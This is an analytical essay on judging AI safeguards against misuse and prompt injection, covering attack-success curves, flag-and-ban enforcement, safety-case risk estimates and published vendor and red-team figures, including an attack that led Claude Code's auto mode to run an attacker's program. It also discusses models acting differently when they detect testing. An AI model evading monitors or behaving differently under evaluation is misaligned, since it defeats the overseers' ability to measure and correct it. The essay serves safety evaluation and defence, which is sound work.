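In the first half of 2026, users made 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. That is 10.6% of the appeals, up from 3.3% in the previous half-year, but only 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably between 0.4% and 10.6%, because many people who are banned unfairly don't appeal, and those who do are more likely than average to have a good case. That range, from 42,000 accounts to about 1.2 million, is too wide to show how well the monitoring works.

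Anthropic's figures don't include the share of harmful attempts that its monitors flag, and OpenAI's guides don't give the number of flags that leads to a ban. Without these numbers, an outsider can't calculate the ceiling for either company. Secrecy may be justified, since exact thresholds would help attackers, but the companies could still give them to a trusted tester.

### Reporting success against flags

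The most useful test runs on accounts that the provider monitors but has exempted from bans. The tester makes the full number of attempts, and the provider records when each flag is raised. They can then apply any enforcement rule to the same log. Suppose an attack succeeds on attempt 60, after flags on attempts 12, 31 and 58. If access ended at the third flag, the success wouldn't count, because the attacker would have been banned before attempt 60. It would count if access ended at the fourth flag, or if a ban triggered by the third flag took ten more attempts to take effect.

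This method uses the real order of successes and flags, so it needs no assumption that they are independent. For simple repeated sampling, the tester can use a version of the exact estimator described earlier, which is more precise. If the attempts at a request included k successes and f flags, then

P(success before the r-th flag) = 1 − C(f, r) / C(k + f, r)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With 2 successes, 8 flags and a limit of five, the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. The formula needs at least r successes and flags in total, so a high limit takes a long test.

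A replayed log cannot show whether a real attacker would have given up or changed methods after a warning. The result also depends on the choice of attack. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that attacks designed to save queries can raise far more flags than necessary, so a test that uses only such attacks will make monitoring look too effective. The test should include at least one attack designed to raise few flags.

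The tester can then plot two curves, one of success against total attempts and one of success against flagged attempts. A provider can use the second to see what any limit on flags would achieve. Each needs a statement of the enforcement rule: what counts as a flag, how many end access, how long flags last, how quickly the provider acts, and whether it links accounts. For the example in this section, with the mixed group of ordinary users, a summary might look like this:

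| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Enforcement rule | Access ends immediately at the 5th flag in a month; accounts not linked |
| Attempts flagged | 5% |
| Success within 100 attempts, no enforcement | 63% |
| Success within 100 attempts, one account under the rule | 55% |
| Success before the 1st, 5th and 25th flag, no limit on attempts | 17%, 60%, 99% |
| Ordinary users banned per month | 0.37% |

The row for ordinary users has to come from the provider's own traffic, because a set of harmful requests contains no requests from ordinary users. Without that row, a rule that bans every user the first time they are flagged would look like the best safeguard in the table.

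## Judging a deployment from its curve

Before a company releases a model, someone has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) frames this decision as a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use. If the model can't help with a given harm, the argument can rest on that. Otherwise, it has to rest on the safeguards, and the success-budget curve becomes part of the evidence.

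### Reading the curve for a population of attackers

To get from a curve to an estimate of harm, the decision-maker has to estimate who might attack, how much each attacker can spend, and how many successes the harm takes. In this invented example, 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, and each needs only one success:

| Attackers | Attempts each can make | Chance of success | Expected successes |
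|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10 | 5% | 45 |
| 90 | 100 | 40% | 36 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 85% | 8.5 |
| 1,000 in total | | | 89.5 |

About 90 attackers succeed, and half of them come from the group that can make only ten attempts. Each attacker in that group has a small chance of success, but the group is 90 times as large as the one with the largest budget.

Suppose the developer can make only one of two improvements. Better refusal training would halve the success rate at ten attempts without changing the rest of the curve, which would prevent 22.5 successes a year. Better monitoring would stop every attack by its hundredth attempt, which would lower the chance of success for people who can make 10,000 attempts to 40% and prevent 4.5 successes a year. The training is the better choice if every success does the same harm. But people who can make 10,000 attempts may also be better at using the answers.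 If each of their successes did 100 times as much harm, they would account for 91% of the total harm, and the monitoring would prevent 20 times as much harm as the training. If a single success could be catastrophic, the chance of at least one matters more than the expected number.

The table also assumes that each of the 1,000 people has to find their own way past the safeguards. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, people with ten attempts may do as well as people with 10,000. If everyone had an 85% chance, 850 attackers would succeed instead of 90. Where a reusable jailbreak is plausible, the developer should do the calculation with and without one, and estimate how long a leaked jailbreak would keep working.

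### From requests to finished projects

The percentages in that table are the chances that a person succeeds, but a success-budget curve usually shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. The two numbers can be very different. Suppose an attack breaks 85% of 200 requests, and a harmful project needs answers to 20 of them. If each of the 20 had an independent 85% chance, an attacker would get all 20 answers only 3.9% of the time. But requests that are hard for one attacker tend to be hard for others too. If every attacker breaks the same 170 requests, the chance of getting all 20 answers is 100% for everyone when all 20 are among those 170, and zero if any is not.

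The attacker's total budget also has to be converted to the unit on the curve, which is usually attempts per request. An attacker with 10,000 attempts in total and 20 requests has an average of 500 attempts per request, so ASR@500 is a better guide than ASR@10,000, although the attacker would use fewer attempts on easy requests and more on hard ones.

Even at the right budget, the curve omits much of what determines whether an attacker's project succeeds. An attacker might find a missing answer in a textbook, or have all 20 answers and still fail in the laboratory. A better estimate needs data on how far each tester gets through a whole project in a given time, and a separate estimate of what people can do with the answers.

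### A safety case built on red-team time

Clymer and colleagues work through such an estimate for one type of attacker, a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In their example, a hypothetical developer hires skilled red-teamers and pays them for getting past the safeguards. The red-teamers can work through a set of harmful requests in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Plotting requests fulfilled against time gives a curve for each red-teamer.

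Constant bans would disrupt this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. When a red-teamer does something that would have led to a ban, the developer tells them and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Some ways of getting past the checks are illegal, so experts have to estimate how much those methods would help.

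The next step is to work out how much the delay matters. Let Q be the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per day if the model had no safeguards, and E(r) the extra days needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. Progress that would have taken r/Q days now takes r/Q + E(r), so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of causing the harm within t days, without and with safeguards. The expected harm per year is then

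risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of people who try each year, D is the damage from one success, and f(t) is the distribution of how long they keep trying. The developer calculates this for the safeguarded model and subtracts the risk if the model didn't exist. The paper's formula for that baseline uses p_pre, which looks like a misprint for the chance of success with no model.

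In this invented example, 100 people try each year, and the safeguards double the time that any amount of progress takes:

| Days before giving up | People | Chance with no model | Chance with no safeguards | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 20 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 120 | 10 | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.74 | 5.40 | 1.75 |

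The model would add 4.66 successes a year without safeguards and 1.01 with them, on top of the 0.74 that would happen anyway. The developer multiplies the added successes by the damage per success to get the added risk, then compares that risk with a limit set in advance.

The red team supplies only the delay, and experts estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much damage a success would do, and how likely success is without the model. They also estimate Q and p_pre, with help from tests of the model's abilities. The risk is proportional to the number of people and to the damage, so an error in either changes the estimated risk by the same factor. Errors about persistence are harder to spot. If 50 people gave up after 30 days instead of 70, and 30 people kept going for 120 days instead of 10, the model would add 2.15 successes a year instead of 1.01, with the same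 safeguards and the same number of attackers.

The formula also assumes that attackers keep using the model no matter how much the safeguards slow them down. With a long enough delay, p_post falls below the chance of success without the model, so the model appears to reduce risk. Real attackers would probably stop using it and go back to a search engine, so it is safer to treat a negative result as zero.

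Clymer and colleagues treat the estimate as provisional. In their plan, the developer keeps the red team working after release, buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the risk is on course to exceed the limit. In a simulation with example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be much too slow if someone with the jailbreak could cause the harm in days, a case Clymer and colleagues leave open.

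### Objections to the estimate

Multiplying several guesses produces a number that looks far more precise than it is. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their own calculation is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". But a developer who skips the calculation still relies on guesses about attackers, and nobody else can check them. Writing the guesses down lets the developer try the lowest and highest plausible values. If the risk stays below the limit across that range, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If some values put the risk above the limit and others below it, the calculation can't settle the decision, and reporting only a middle value would hide that.

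Always choosing the cautious value could also block a model that poses little risk, because doubling each of five factors raises the estimate 32-fold. Clymer and colleagues worry that such evaluations would end up "crying wolf".

Another objection is that attackers can go elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that someone refused by one model will probably try several. If a rival model gives the same help with weaker safeguards, keeping a new model off the market prevents little harm. The developer can allow for this by including rival models in the baseline. The objection is weakest when the new model is more capable than its rivals, which is also when the decision matters most.

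The hardest objection to answer is that models may behave differently in tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 43% of the audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit wasn't a jailbreak test, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. If awareness makes a model refuse more often during tests, the measured curve understates attack success. Clymer and colleagues discounted this concern in 2025, partly because models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably, but that assumption is less safe now. A developer could at least disguise some attacks as ordinary traffic and check whether they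 succeed more often.

### Reading developers' figures

Developers publish figures for both misuse and prompt injection, and the two should be read differently. In misuse, the user is the attacker, and the provider can close the account. In prompt injection, the user is usually a victim, and the attacker is whoever planted the instructions in a web page or file. That person may have no account to close. Every agent that reads the page also gives the attacker another attempt. If a hostile page works 0.1% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, it will hijack about ten of them.

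Anthropic keeps the two threats under separate headings in its system cards, the long reports that accompany its models, and tests prompt injection with adaptive attackers. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave rates for different numbers of attempts. These are the prompt-injection figures as VentureBeat reported them:

| Setting | 1 attempt | Within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
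| Graphical interface, with safeguards | not quoted | 57.1% |
| Coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% |

If every attempt in the graphical setting had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 98% within 20 attempts. It was only 78.6% after 200, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. The safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time. No attempt succeeded against the same model in the coding test, so a single figure for "Opus 4.6" would mean very little.

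Across 19 scenarios, *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and "near-zero" for 100. "Near-zero" is too vague to use. If attempts are independent and succeed 0.1% of the time on average, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be anything from 0.1% to 9.5%, depending on how much the scenarios differ.

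It can also be unclear what a rate measures. Digital Applied (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, from coding tests with an adaptive attacker and 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the attacker failed in more than 99% of scenarios. If it is the share of attempts that worked, and all the scenarios were equally hard, the attacker would break 56% of them within 200 attempts.

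The recent figures for misuse are harder to place on a curve. OpenAI gives a single refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra, and Gray Swan's rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon are for one attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". How reassuring that is depends on how long people searched for one and what help they had.

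The attack success rate for single messages can be a poor predictor of the rate in multi-turn conversations. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with both. From single messages to multi-turn conversations, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite, so readers can't simply scale up a single-message rate to estimate a multi-turn one. Settings also affect the rate. Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate by about 45 points.

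*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report on each major deployment configuration separately. For example, the two deployments in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) share an underlying model, but Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Judging both requires a separate curve and a separate estimate of who might attack for each deployment.

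### Two tests of Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, its programming agent. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, and the user isn't asked to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a prompt-injection test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a similar mode of OpenAI's Codex, succeeded 5.83% of the time.

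The attacks came from a search against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested. The result therefore shows how well old attacks transfer when someone repeats them, but not how well an attacker would do by adapting to auto mode. Even for similar attacks, zero broken scenarios out of 72 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4% of scenarios broken within ten attempts.

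The test is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. With the permission checks off, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to block.

Nineteen days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, published the post *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), which describes an attack designed for this target. In the attack, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and Claude Code ends up running the attacker's program. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger ran three variants five times each and called the results representative of a motivated attack, "but not comprehensive". Cyber Security News reported 3, 3 and 4 successes, or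 10 out of 15 (67%). The 95% interval is roughly 38% to 88% if all the runs had the same chance of success.

The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs repeated attacks made for another model, while Rehberger repeated one finished attack made for this one. Neither test gives a success-budget curve for an attacker who starts from nothing, because that curve would have to include the work of designing the attack. The tests may also cover different types of attack. In Rehberger's, the attacker prepared an environment in which the agent's own reasonable-looking steps caused the damage. The agent never obeyed a hostile instruction, so Willison (2026) accepts a reader's point that this wasn't classic prompt injection.

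The Next Web reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the system was working as designed. Whether 67% makes auto mode unacceptable depends partly on the alternative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use an agent that asked for approval, and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The commands weren't designed to fool the classifier, so the comparison applies to ordinary accidents and crude attacks. Auto mode may well be an improvement for someone who would otherwise click "approve" all day. Rehberger's result matters more for someone whose agent reads untrusted pages on a computer full of passwords. He and Willison both recommend isolating the agent from anything valuable.

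Real attackers can also search on a much larger scale than either test. In a competition described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt-injection attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time.

### A score without a budget

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on the refusals. One evaluation measures whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The testers imitate a motivated attacker's access by using proprietary models through the companies' own services and running open models locally without safety classifiers.

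The index defines the refusal rate as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. It doesn't specify a number of attempts, so the rate can't be matched to how many attempts an attacker can make. The index's combined score also rises when a model answers more harmless requests, even if it refuses no more harmful ones. This makes sense in a guide for customers, because a model that refuses everything is useless. For a deployment decision, the separate refusal rate is more informative than the combined score, but it is still at most one point on a curve. Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated attacks.

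### Accepting or rejecting a published curve

Some faults make a curve unusable, while others only limit the conclusions it can support. For example, a curve from a weak attack still gives a lower bound on what a real attacker with the same access could achieve.

| Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the curve cover the right threat, misuse or prompt injection? | Reject it |
| Does it state what the percentage counts: attempts, requests, scenarios or people? | Reject it |
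| Does it state the unit of the budget and the largest budget tested? | Reject it |
| Did the testers attack the configuration that people will use? | Reject it, unless the safeguards are the same |
| Did someone check the judge's successes and a sample of its failures? | Treat the rates as provisional |
| Does the largest budget match what the likely attackers can spend? | Use it only up to that budget |
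| Did at least one strong, recent attack adapt to this system? | Treat the rates as minimums |
| Are there enough requests to tell an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one? | Ask for a larger test |
| If the case relies on bans, does the report state the rule and how many harmless users it affects? | Use the curve without bans |
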